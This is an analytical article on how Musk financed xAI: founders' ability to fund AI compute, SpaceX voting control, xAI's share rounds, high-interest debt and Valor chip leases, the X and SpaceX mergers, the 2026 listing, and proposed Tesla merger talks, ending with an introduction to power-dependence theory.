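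Some other AI fortunes did worse in November. Nvidia's shares lost 25% in 30 days, and its co-founder Jensen Huang lost $44 billion, a quarter of his fortune, according to iG's *Musk atinge US$ 890 bi; chefe da Nvidia perde US$ 44 bi* (2026). Ellison lost $22 billion, and by Bloomberg's figures his fortune fell about 40% in the twelve months to mid-November. Bezos, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg became richer in November, so founders' fortunes don't always fall together. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also have large older businesses that investors can still value when they doubt AI.

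### Selling shares without losing the vote

Musk also has little reason to worry that selling shares would lose him control, as another founder might. He could sell nearly all of the SpaceX shares he fully owns and still have about half the votes.

When Musk sells a ten-vote share, the buyer normally gets a one-vote share, so Musk loses ten votes and the total number of votes falls by nine. He can also vote 1.302 billion unvested ten-vote shares while they remain outstanding, even though he hasn't yet met the conditions for owning them outright. One billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars. The rest depend on market values and on data centres outside Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing per year. He can't turn any of these shares into money until they vest.

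The prospectus gives share counts as of 1 May, adjusted for the shares that SpaceX planned to sell in the listing. Those counts have changed since the banks that ran the listing used their option to buy 83 million extra shares. Other holders may also have converted ten-vote shares, and SpaceX may have issued new stock when it bought Cursor, which makes AI coding software, for $60 billion. In October, Google Finance showed 8.09 billion shares outstanding, which fits the one-vote class alone. It also showed a market value of $2.13 trillion at $156.76 a share, which implies about 13.59 billion shares of both classes, including about 5.50 billion ten-vote shares.

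| | Prospectus counts | October 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-vote shares | 7.49 billion | 8.09 billion |
| Ten-vote shares | 5.60 billion | 5.50 billion |
| All votes | 63.52 billion | 63.09 billion |
| Musk's votes | 53.04 billion | 53.04 billion |
| Musk's portion of the votes | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Ten-vote shares he could sell and keep a majority | 3.87 billion | 3.91 billion |

Musk's votes are his 0.85 billion one-vote shares plus ten times his 5.219 billion ten-vote shares, vested and unvested. The table leaves out his options and assumes that his holdings haven't changed since the prospectus. If he sells s billion ten-vote shares, he keeps a majority as long as

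53.04 − 10s > ½ (63.09 − 9s).

This simplifies to 21.5 > 5.5s, so s must be less than about 3.91 billion. He has 3.917 billion vested ten-vote shares, and selling all of them would leave him with 49.8% of the votes. The estimate of the ten-vote class depends on a rounded market value, so his actual share might be a bare majority or slightly below 49.8%.

He could raise more by selling his one-vote shares first, because he gives up only one vote with each. He could sell all 849 million of them and then 3.75 billion ten-vote shares, a total of 4.6 billion, or 97% of the shares he fully owns. At the 2 December price, these would be worth $644 billion. He would still have half the votes, though his remaining vested shares would make up about 1.2% of the company. He would also still hold most of the ten-vote class, which elects a majority of the board.

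His unvested shares are a large part of why he could sell so many shares and keep his majority. If SpaceX cancelled them, he could sell only about 2.7 billion ten-vote shares before losing it, assuming he kept his one-vote shares. Exercising his options would cost about $2.9 billion and give him 350 million more ten-vote shares. He could then sell every ten-vote share he now fully owns and still have 55% of the votes. If SpaceX issued a billion new one-vote shares to others, the number of ten-vote shares he could sell would fall by only about 91 million.

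He would probably stop selling long before he reached these voting limits, because buyers would demand a large discount.

### How far each fortune would go

The next table applies the 23.8% tax rate to all six fortunes. The first column of figures shows how much of each fortune its owner would have to sell to pay for one gigawatt at today's share prices, and the second shows how much he would have to sell if his selling lowered the average price by 20%. The last column shows how many full years he could pay for a place at the frontier, assuming the yearly bill starts at $70 billion, about what SpaceX is likely to spend on AI in 2026, and doubles each year. The number of years is the same with or without the 20% fall in price.

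| Person | Fortune sold for 1 GW | Fortune sold for 1 GW, prices 20% lower | Full years at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 6% | 8% | 3 |
| Bezos | 15% | 19% | 2 |
| Page | 24% | 30% | 1 |
| Brin | 26% | 32% | 1 |
| Zuckerberg | 26% | 33% | 1 |
| Ellison | 38% | 48% | 1 |

**One cluster.** Each of the six could pay for a one-gigawatt cluster, though Ellison would have to give up much of his stake in Oracle. Bezos has put nearly $30 billion into his rocket company Blue Origin and still owns more than 93% of it, according to Nairametrics, but he spread that money over more than two decades. A cluster needs a larger sum within a year or two, and founders rarely sell stock that fast. Page and Brin had each sold a little over $11 billion of stock since Google's listing in 2004, according to 24 Канал's *Українців немає, проте купа росіян* (2026). They could sell more stock more easily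 than most founders, because each also holds hundreds of millions of nonvoting Alphabet shares.

Several clusters totaling five gigawatts cost $220 billion. Paying for them would mean selling $289 billion of shares at today's prices, or shares now worth $361 billion if prices fell by 20%. Bezos would have to sell nearly everything he has. Musk could afford them after June 2027 and still have a large part of his fortune left. Ten gigawatts would take between $577 billion and $722 billion of Musk's $890 billion, and a fall of only 20% seems optimistic for sales that large.

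If competition continued, no personal fortune could cover the whole bill for long. Even if the bill only doubled every year, which is slow by SpaceX's recent standards, Musk would run out of money in the fourth year and Bezos in the third. The calculation also assumes that share prices would hold up while the largest individual shareholders sold for years.

If the company has customers, its owner would need to cover only the gap between what it spends and what it earns. SpaceX spent $10.0 billion more cash than it brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Musk could cover a gap of that size by selling about $13 billion of shares each quarter. The gap is likely to grow, because SpaceX expects to spend about twice as much in the fourth quarter. It had $51 billion in cash after subtracting debts and leases, but Hargreaves Lansdown still expects it to need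 more money within six months. The firm thinks that, on an optimistic view, SpaceX could fund itself by 2028.

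## How xAI raised money before it joined SpaceX

Musk appears to have paid for only a small part of xAI himself. Between its founding in 2023 and its merger with SpaceX in February 2026, the company raised about $39.5 billion by selling shares and $5 billion by borrowing. It also obtained about $10.8 billion for chips from a leasing fund run by Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has long backed Musk's companies.

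### Five share sales

xAI raised its equity by selling preferred shares. If someone buys the company cheaply, or it closes, holders of preferred shares get back what they paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the company does well, they can convert their shares into ordinary ones. xAI sold five series, each at a higher price than the last.

| Series | Date | Price per share | Cash raised | Company's valuation | Main investors |
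|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | $1.00 | $0.75 billion | Not public | Not public |
| B | May 2024 | $11.97 | $7.0 billion | About $24 billion | Valor, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Kingdom Holding |
| C | December 2024 | $21.65 | $6.0 billion | About $50 billion | Most of the above, BlackRock, Morgan Stanley, Nvidia, AMD, state funds of Qatar and Oman |
| D | Mid-2025 | $36.56 | $6.4 billion | About $105 billion | SpaceX ($2.0 billion) |
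| E | Late 2025 to January 2026 | $75.46 | $19.4 billion | About $230 billion | Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, Baron, Qatar's state fund, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, Nvidia, Cisco |

The prices and sums come from SpaceX's prospectus, because SpaceX had to publish xAI's accounts with its own. Some differ from what xAI announced. In May 2024, for example, xAI announced a Series B of $6 billion, but the total in the prospectus is higher, so xAI must have sold another $1 billion of these shares at the same price.

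The valuations for Series B, C and E are those the press reported at the time, but the Series D valuation is an estimate. SpaceX acquired about 3.13 billion xAI shares in the merger, including about 260 million that investors had bought in Series E. The remaining 2.88 billion or so were worth about $105 billion at the Series D price, excluding employees' options. The same method gives $236 billion for Series E, close to the reported figure.

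Early reports of the last round were wrong about how much of it was equity. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* described a package of equity and debt. According to The Edge Singapore, the plan was for about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, and xAI did not separate the two when it announced the completed round the following January. But Series E alone brought in $19.4 billion, so almost all of the $20 billion was equity. The chip lease that the press had counted as part of the package was in addition to that $20 billion.

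Investors evidently wanted the shares. According to TechInformed, Musk denied in September 2025 that xAI was about to raise $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation. Within about four months, the company had raised nearly twice that amount at a higher valuation. On paper, Series B investors had made more than six times their money in under two years, and Series D investors had doubled theirs in about six months. Like OpenAI's co-founders in 2017, investors with returns like these had little reason to press Musk about control. Each Series A share carried ten votes, but shares in the four later and much larger series carried one each.

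### What Musk put in

The amount Musk personally invested in xAI is not public. He may have bought much of Series A, since its shares carried ten votes each and suited a founder who wanted to keep control. But even the whole series would have cost him only $750 million. He could also have bought shares in the later rounds.

In 2025 a trust of Musk's paid $1.42 billion for ordinary shares from current and former employees. SpaceX reports this purchase for the combined group and does not specify whether the shares were in SpaceX or xAI. In either case, the money went to the employees and did not fund xAI's work.

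The contributions of Musk's other companies are easier to trace:

- SpaceX bought about 55 million Series D shares, which at $36.56 each cost $2.0 billion. In 2025 it also paid an existing xAI shareholder $600 million for ordinary shares, but that money went to the seller and not to xAI.
- X, the social network formerly called Twitter, held 250 million Series A shares, worth $250 million at the issue price. X may have provided something other than cash for them, so the table leaves them out.
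- Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest $2.0 billion. It paid in March, after the merger, and received SpaceX shares instead of xAI shares.

Musk controlled these investments, but he owned less than half of SpaceX and a smaller fraction of Tesla, so their other shareholders bore most of the cost. Tesla got some of its money back as a supplier. From 2024 to April 2026, xAI bought about $1.0 billion of goods and services from Tesla, mostly Megapacks, the large batteries that steady a data centre's power supply.

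### Borrowing at 12.5%

In June 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion, all due in 2030. It sold $3 billion of notes, which are tradable loans, and took out a $1 billion loan, both at a fixed interest rate of 12.5%. It took out another $1 billion loan at 7.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate that moves with the market. Interest on the total came to roughly $620 million a year.

xAI pledged assets as collateral, and the lenders on the two loans had a first claim on what it pledged to them. Several subsidiaries also guaranteed the debt, which means they promised to pay if the borrower did not. One was CTC Property, which has a data centre campus, and another was MZX, which rents generating equipment for the group. The lenders could therefore pursue the companies that held much of xAI's physical business.

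The interest rate gives a rough idea of how risky the lenders thought xAI was. Suppose they expected to recover half their money in a default and wanted only the average return of a safe loan. An extra 7.25 points of interest would then make up for a 14.5% chance of default each year, because half of 14.5% is 7.25%. Over five years, the chance of default would be 54%. The lenders' real estimate was probably much lower, since they also wanted to be paid for bearing uncertainty and for holding debt that is hard to sell. Still, the rate was high for a secured loan to a company that shareholders had just valued at around $100 billion.

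Shareholders and lenders could reasonably disagree about xAI. A shareholder could make many times his money if the company succeeded, so he might accept a high chance of losing it all. A lender could earn no more than the agreed interest, and had to rely for repayment on chips that lose value quickly and a business that was losing money.

The lenders' fears seem to have eased after the next share sale. At the end of 2025 SpaceX estimated the fair value of the notes at $3.17 billion, about 6% more than xAI owed on them. A buyer who paid that price and held the notes until 2030 would earn around 11% a year.

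In March 2026 SpaceX repaid all three parts early with a new bank loan at about 4.6% interest. The banks were lending to a group with profitable satellite internet services, and they asked for no collateral. SpaceX paid $739 million in early repayment penalties on xAI's $5 billion. Together with about eight months of interest, the penalties gave the original lenders a return of roughly 23%, and they never had to use their collateral.

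xAI had also taken on about $12.5 billion of older debt when it acquired X in March 2025. That debt went back to the purchase of Twitter and did not pay for AI data centres.

### The chip-leasing vehicle

xAI wanted to own most of its data centres, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely heavily on cloud companies. But it could not pay for all of its plans, according to *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), which relays a report by The Information. Valor therefore set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company or partnership that borrows money and holds particular assets. This one, Valor Compute Infrastructure, would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI.

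The first transaction covered $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for it, according to Apollo's announcement in tED magazine, *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. If all of that was debt, investors in the vehicle supplied the other $1.9 billion as equity. Nvidia was the "anchor" investor, alongside institutions that invest through Valor. Press reports put Nvidia's planned contribution at up to $2 billion, but for a much larger package.

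The money then moved in a circle:

1. The vehicle paid for the chips with its investors' and lenders' money and became their legal owner.
2. CTC Property, the xAI subsidiary, rented them. Under the "triple net" lease, it also had to cover taxes, insurance and maintenance.
3. The vehicle used the rent to repay its lenders with interest, and what remained went to its investors.
4. At the end of the lease, xAI could buy the chips, according to The Information's report.

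Under the first lease, xAI must pay $6.99 billion in total, about $1.6 billion more than the cost of the equipment. Equal monthly instalments over five years would imply interest of about 11% a year. The true rate was probably higher, because xAI paid $885 million before the end of 2025, much more than equal instalments would require. Leasing was therefore hardly cheaper than the 12.5% notes, but it let xAI raise money from investors who preferred a claim on chips to a claim on the company.

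SpaceX's accountants treated the arrangement as borrowing, not as a genuine sale and lease. They kept the chips among the group's assets and recorded the $4.5 billion the group owed Valor at the end of 2025 as debt. Quartz's *Musk's xAI raises $20 billion* explained that the vehicle, not xAI, would hold the debt. This is true of the money the vehicle borrowed, but it understates xAI's own obligation.

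#### Who would have lost

If xAI had stopped paying, the vehicle could have taken back the chips and rented or sold them to someone else. If this had happened at the start and the equipment had brought in half its price, or $2.7 billion, the lenders would have received all of it and still lost $0.8 billion of their $3.5 billion. Nvidia and the other investors in the vehicle would have lost their entire $1.9 billion.

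Lenders knew that chips lose value. When xAI and Valor sought up to $12 billion of debt in mid-2025, some lenders wanted repayment within three years, according to The Paypers' *xAI seeks USD 12 billion for AI data centre expansion*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. If the chips lose a quarter of their original price each year, the first batch is worth $2.7 billion after two years. At that point, a borrower repaying $3.5 billion evenly would owe $2.1 billion on a five-year loan but $1.2 billion on a three-year loan. The shorter loan is much safer for the lender if new chips make the old ones obsolete sooner than expected.

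xAI's other assets were also at risk. Verdict reported that the chips, and not xAI's broader assets, would secure the debt. But X.AI Corp., the xAI subsidiary that owned CTC Property, guaranteed some of CTC Property's obligations under the lease, so the vehicle could have demanded money from X.AI Corp. as well as taking the chips. The guarantee would have reduced the losses above unless X.AI Corp. had been unable to pay too. Since the merger, SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries has guaranteed the leases, which puts most of the risk on SpaceX's shareholders as long as SpaceX can pay.

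#### Valor on both sides

Valor's founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board and on the board committee that oversees executives' pay, including Musk's. Before the listing, funds connected to Valor held about 503 million SpaceX shares with one vote each, around 7% of that class. Valor had also invested in xAI.

This gives him conflicting interests. Higher rent is good for the investors in Valor's leasing fund and bad for SpaceX's shareholders, and he has duties to both. CTC Property and Valor signed a second lease in January 2026, for payments of $6.63 billion, and a third in April, for $6.59 billion. The conflict grew after the merger, because by April CTC Property belonged to SpaceX, so a SpaceX subsidiary was renting chips from a SpaceX director's firm.

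SpaceX discloses all three leases, which total $20.2 billion in payments, as related-party transactions. It planned to have its audit committee review such deals once it listed, without the votes of directors who had an interest in them, but it signed these leases before then. This does not prove that the terms were unfair to SpaceX, and the implied interest on the first lease is close to what unrelated lenders charged xAI. But the largest single provider of chip finance was friendly to Musk, had profited from his success before, and would lose a great deal if the two fell out.

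### How fast xAI used the money

During the October 2025 fundraising, Parameter's *Nvidia pumps $2 billion into Elon Musk's xAI* put xAI's cash use at $1 billion a month. Parameter is a minor news site, but SpaceX's accounts support a figure of that size. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025. About $4.6 billion of this was depreciation, amortization and share-based pay, which use no cash, so operations used roughly $1.7 billion in cash. Capital expenditure of $12.7 billion brought the total to $14.5 billion, or $1.2 billion a month. Interest added about $0.1 billion a month.

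AI capital expenditure alone rose from an average of about $0.5 billion a month in the first half of 2025 to $1.6 billion in the second half and about $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The $19.4 billion from Series E would have lasted 19 months at the reported rate of $1 billion a month, but only about seven at $2.6 billion.

xAI raised money faster than it spent it. By the end of 2025, it had raised roughly $44 billion from share sales, the notes and loans, and the first lease. Its operations and capital projects, including X's, used about $20 billion over 2024 and 2025. After interest, xAI probably still had well over $10 billion in cash, though it also had large unpaid bills for equipment.

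### How much was outside money

The table adds up what xAI had raised or arranged by the end of January 2026. It includes the first two leases, counted at the value of the chips they financed, and leaves out X's older debt.

| Source | Amount | Portion of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Share sales, except to SpaceX | $37.5 billion | 68% |
| SpaceX's purchase of Series D shares | $2.0 billion | 4% |
| Notes and loans | $5.0 billion | 9% |
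| Chip-leasing vehicle, first two leases | $10.8 billion | 19% |
| Total | $55.3 billion | 100% |

Adding Tesla's $2.0 billion would bring the total to $57.3 billion and raise the share from companies Musk ran to 7%. If Musk had also bought every Series A share that X did not hold, he and his companies would have supplied about 8%. Outsiders therefore provided at least about 92%, unless he invested a lot in the later rounds without disclosing it.

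Musk might have been able to pay for much more of xAI himself. To have $55 billion left after tax, he would have had to sell about $73 billion of shares, or 12% of his fortune, which Bloomberg valued at $627 billion in December 2025. That is only slightly more than the fraction he sold to buy Twitter. But SpaceX had not yet listed, so he would have had to sell mostly Tesla stock, and sales that large would probably have lowered its price. Outside investors and lenders let him build xAI without selling that stock.

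## How mergers and a stock listing widened xAI's sources of money

By the third quarter of 2026, xAI no longer relied on private investors. Musk had combined it with X in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX had sold shares to the public that June. In the third quarter, SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI data centres and equipment, nearly as much as xAI had raised in its largest private share sale. In December 2026, directors of SpaceX and Tesla were negotiating a merger, which would also give Musk access to Tesla's money.

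### X: data, users and old debt

xAI paid for X with new shares, so the purchase took no cash. Musk controlled both companies and announced the values himself: $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X, after subtracting about $12 billion of X's debt. Before that subtraction, X's value was $45 billion, almost exactly what he and his partners had paid for Twitter in 2022. X's shareholders received about 29% of the combined company.

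That was a good price for a business in X's condition. SpaceX reports that X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 because it lost advertisers. What is now SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $2.6 billion that year, nearly all from X. Its adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and some one-off costs) was $347 million. SpaceX, xAI and X together paid $1.6 billion in interest, probably most of it on X's loans.

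X therefore had no spare cash to give xAI. But it had a constant supply of new posts, which xAI could use to train its models, and hundreds of millions of users to whom xAI could offer Grok. Other companies pay for X's data, and that income rose by $90 million in 2024. This is some evidence that the data is valuable, but the increase would not cover one day of a cluster's construction at SpaceX's present rate of spending.

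Money may have flowed mainly from xAI to X. After the merger, anyone who bought xAI shares was also supporting X and its debts. The AI business's debt repayments rose by $6.8 billion in 2025, though some of that was probably refinancing. Musk's partners in the Twitter purchase exchanged their shares in a shrinking advertising business for shares in an AI company that investors were eager to fund.

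### The price of xAI

SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, again paying in shares. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company. xAI was priced at $75.46 a share and SpaceX at $526.59, so each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SpaceX later split each share into five, so its merger price equals about $105 per current share.

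An investor who put $1 million into xAI's last private round received 13,252 xAI shares. These became 1,899 SpaceX shares in the merger and 9,495 after the split, worth about $1.33 million at the closing price on 2 December.

Musk led both companies and held the deciding votes in both, so no independent buyer and seller bargained over the price. xAI's value did have an outside reference, because investors had just paid $75.46 a share in its Series E. Some of them, such as Valor, were close to Musk, but they were spending their clients' money. SpaceX's value had risen quickly since December 2025, when insiders sold shares at $421, valuing the company at about $800 billion. At $421 a share, xAI's investors would have received 25% more SpaceX shares than they did.

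The ratio mattered a great deal to anyone who owned shares in only one of the two companies. Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI was worth only $150 billion. The combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion, and xAI's investors would own a fifth of it, or $230 billion. They would have gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's earlier shareholders. Musk owned shares in both companies. If he owned the same fraction of each, his gain and his loss would cancel out. He would profit from a high price for xAI only if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX.

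xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, with X beneath it. A parent company doesn't automatically owe its subsidiary's debts, so this structure initially kept xAI's lenders and anyone suing xAI or X from claiming SpaceX's rockets and satellites. SpaceX soon gave up part of that protection by guaranteeing xAI's chip leases and borrowing in its own name to repay xAI's loans.

### What Starlink contributed

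SpaceX restated its accounts as if SpaceX, xAI and X had always been one company, because Musk had controlled all three. The figures for 2023 to 2025 therefore show what the three companies earned and spent in total, although SpaceX and xAI could not freely use each other's money before the merger.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
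| Cash used for investment | 4.9 | 10.8 | 19.6 | 16.7 |
| Cash from financing | 0.4 | 11.8 | 26.4 | 7.1 |

In 2025 the combined businesses generated $6.8 billion in cash from operations and spent $20.7 billion on capital assets, including $12.7 billion for AI. The table's investment figure is lower because it subtracts proceeds from selling securities. Lenders and investors supplied $26.4 billion, nearly twice the $13.9 billion shortfall, and the businesses kept the rest as cash. Two years earlier, the same businesses had needed almost no outside money. Roughly $7.5 billion of the early 2026 investment went into securities that SpaceX could resell.

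SpaceX's satellite and rocket businesses spent about as much as they earned in 2025, which left little for AI. Their adjusted EBITDA was $7.8 billion, and their capital expenditure, which excludes AI spending, was about $8.0 billion. SpaceX could have released some money for AI by spending less on Starship, its new rocket, but it didn't do so on any large scale. Starlink, its satellite internet service, is still often described as the source of Musk's AI money. The Next Web called it "the cash machine funding everything else", and it was SpaceX's only profitable segment as late as the second quarter of 2026.

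Starlink's larger contribution was to strengthen SpaceX's credit. Lenders want a borrower with steady income that doesn't depend on AI, and Starlink's operating profit rose from $0.5 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2025. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) estimated SpaceX's 2025 EBITDA without xAI at $7.5 billion, close to the figure SpaceX later disclosed, and attributed nearly all of it to growth at Starlink.

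### Cheaper debt, then public money

One month after the merger was announced, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to fund it until it arranged longer-term finance. It used part of it to repay xAI's $5 billion of notes and loans and what remained of the debt from the Twitter purchase, which had passed from X to xAI. These repayments, including penalties, came to roughly $14.7 billion, which left about $5 billion for other purposes.

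The banks charged SpaceX between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending on its credit rating, while xAI had paid 7.25 points above a benchmark rate on its floating-rate loan. But SpaceX's contract forbids it to dispose of Starlink outside the group.

The lower rate cut the interest on xAI's $5 billion of debt by about $390 million a year, so SpaceX would need almost two years to recoup the $739 million in early repayment penalties. SpaceX may have thought it worth paying the penalties to free xAI's data centres from lenders' claims before its stock listing.

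The listing in June brought in far more. SpaceX sold shares at $135 each and received about $85.7 billion after costs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Only Anthropic's listing in November has raised more. SpaceX raised more in one month than xAI had raised from all sources in its years as a separate company. The buyers received about 640 million shares with one vote each, which make up nearly 5% of SpaceX's equity but carry only 1% of its votes.

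SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Its bridge loan contract required it to use certain new borrowing to repay the banks, and it appears to have done so, judging by its cash balance. SpaceX had $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of March. The listing and the bonds would have raised this to about $134 billion, but SpaceX (2026) reported $100 billion at the end of June. Repaying the $20 billion loan would explain most of the difference, and the company's heavy spending that quarter could explain the remaining $14 billion or so.

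SpaceX can also pay for companies with its own shares. It completed the $60 billion purchase of Cursor in the third quarter and still had roughly $90 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026). Teslarati is a news site for fans of Musk's companies, but the figure is consistent with Hargreaves Lansdown's finding that SpaceX used $10 billion more cash than it generated that quarter. SpaceX must therefore have paid for Cursor almost entirely in stock. At $140 a share, that would take about 430 million one-vote shares, carrying less than 1% of the votes.

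Even $90 billion would not last long without revenue. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion*. SpaceX has therefore borrowed again, and on 25 October Musk announced that it had raised $40 billion of debt to buy chips. He said it could borrow because "we're investment grade and have Starlink & launch revenue", The Vanguard USA's *Musk* (2026) reports.

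In late November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs led a $44 billion financing for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the deal as the largest of its kind. It is probably the debt Musk had announced in October, since the size and purpose are so similar. At Epoch AI's price for computing hardware, the money would equip about 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity.

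The arrangement resembles xAI's earlier leases from Valor. According to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, a trust plans to issue $40.2 billion of securities to fund another company, which will buy the chips and lease them to SpaceX. The debt should stay off SpaceX's balance sheet, but SpaceX will have to record what it owes under the leases once they begin. Rating agencies gave the main notes preliminary ratings in the A range, meaning they consider default unlikely. xAI had paid at least 11% a year on its first lease.

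Musk claimed in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without large revenue from businesses other than AI data centres. He benefits if customers believe his competitors are short of money, and he probably exaggerated. At about the same time, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, was arranging a $4.3 billion loan backed by chips, and lenders wanted to provide much more. But its bonds due in 2031 yielded 16.57% on 1 December, so investors evidently saw a serious risk that it would not repay them. On its own, xAI would have looked more like CoreWeave than like SpaceX to lenders.

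### The Tesla talks

Musk disclosed on 20 October that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a special committee of directors to consider a merger. By late November the committees were discussing an all-stock deal, according to *SpaceX and Tesla Close In on Merger to Consolidate Musk’s Empire*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The main unsettled question was how many new shares SpaceX would issue to Tesla's shareholders.

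Tesla and SpaceX had no merger agreement when Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board and leads its committee, told them the talks were making progress but she could not guarantee a deal. The companies hoped to announce one before Christmas, according to The Standard's *Tesla and SpaceX race to finalize megamerger terms before Christmas*.

The merger would let Musk use Tesla's cash and future earnings for AI without asking a separate board, and it would give lenders another large business to lend against. It would not itself raise cash, because SpaceX would pay in shares. Musk emphasises what the companies could build together, including robots, data centres in orbit and Terafab, their joint chip-making venture. The merger would also give him control of Tesla, where he now has about 20% of the votes.

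Prices from late November give an idea of how much control Musk would keep if SpaceX and Tesla merged. SpaceX was worth about $1.81 trillion, at $133 a share, and Tesla about $1.58 trillion. Advisers thought Tesla's shareholders would want a premium of around 20%, which would value their shares at $1.9 trillion. SpaceX would have to issue about 14.3 billion new shares, more than it already has. If each new share carried one vote, Tesla's shareholders would own 51% of the merged company and have 18% of its votes. Musk would have a little over 70% of the votes, counting his unvested SpaceX shares, and about a quarter of the equity.

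HSBC estimated that a merger at a 33% premium would cut his stake to about 60%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Biggest Deal In History?* (2026). He owns far less than 60% of either company's equity, so the figure must refer to votes. HSBC may have left out his unvested shares, which would lower the estimate above to about 65%. Either estimate would give him a secure majority.

A merger between Tesla and SpaceX would be harder to complete than the one with xAI. According to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026), both companies' independent committees and boards must approve the deal, as must the holders of more than half of all Tesla shares, counting shares that aren't voted in the total. Regulators in China and the European Union are also likely to examine it. Tesla does a lot of business in China, and the Chinese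 government may object to SpaceX's work as a US military contractor.

Musk may not take part in the negotiations because he has an interest in both companies. He can still stop the deal, since SpaceX has said any transaction needs his approval. The directors must have no financial interest in both sides and no close relationship with anyone who does. Yet Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, citing the Financial Times, reports that all five have long-standing ties to Musk, and that one person familiar with the talks called it naive to think the deal could happen without him.

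Roelof Botha, one of SpaceX's two negotiators, illustrates the difficulty. According to Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, Botha joined PayPal in 2000, which grew partly out of a company Musk had co-founded, and led the investment firm Sequoia until November 2025. Sequoia had invested in xAI. These ties do not show that he would accept bad terms, and shareholders could sue if he did. The Financial Times' sources also described more disagreement between the committees than outsiders assumed.

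### Did Musk need the mergers?

The mergers could be a sign that even Musk could not pay for xAI himself. SpaceX's AI capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was about $40 billion, as much as xAI had ever raised from share sales. To cover this himself, Musk would have had to sell about $52 billion of stock, nearly all of it Tesla's, because he could not yet sell his SpaceX shares. He could perhaps have done this once, but the bill for the fourth quarter is almost as large as the bill for the first nine months.

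xAI was not desperate for money when SpaceX bought it, however. It had just raised $19.4 billion and probably still had more than $10 billion in cash. It could have gone on for some months and then tried another private round or a listing of its own, as Anthropic later did. Musk also gave a technical reason for the merger, which was that SpaceX could launch data centres into orbit. His need for outside money is clear from the size of the bills, but the merger alone doesn't prove it.

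The deals are better evidence that an owner of several companies can raise enormous sums without giving up control. The listing, the June bonds and the November chip financing raised about $155 billion in total, nearly three times what xAI had raised before the merger. Some of this replaced older debt, and SpaceX will spend some of it on rockets and satellites. Bondholders and lessors got no votes and the new shareholders got about 1% of the votes, so Musk still has more than 80%.

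Few other people could do the same. Musk already controlled a company with growing profits, good credit and shares that the public wanted to buy, and he had spent more than two decades building it, largely with other people's money. Someone who owned only an AI company would have to accept loans like xAI's, at 12.5% interest, or give investors more influence.

Merging companies also works best where Musk already holds enough votes to approve the deal. He could move xAI into SpaceX because he controlled both, but he needs other shareholders' consent to add Tesla. If they agree, he will have no other company of comparable size left to merge.

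## How to tell a dependence from a check

A dependence is an owner's need for something that another party supplies. A check is a power to stop the owner or change his conduct, held by someone who has a reason to use it and can bear the consequences. Before it joined SpaceX, xAI appears to have got more than 90% of its money from outsiders. That is a large dependence, but it doesn't show whether any of them could have stopped Musk. Sociologists and economists have studied when supplying money gives someone power over the person who needs it, and their work suggests what to look for.

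### Importance and replaceability

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that power belongs to a relationship, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. In this account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson gives the example of a person who needs a loan to build a house. If only one bank will lend to him, it can make him change his plans. If five banks offer similar terms, he can ignore any one bank's demands.

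Dependence can also be mutual. A bank that has lent most of its money to one builder needs him to succeed. Emerson thought that when two sides depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied this idea to companies and other organisations in *The External Control of Organizations*. According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, they thought one organisation's dependence on another rested on three things: how important the resource is, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Jaquette's example of a supplier without that freedom is an electric company, which can't simply refuse to sell even though every organisation needs it.

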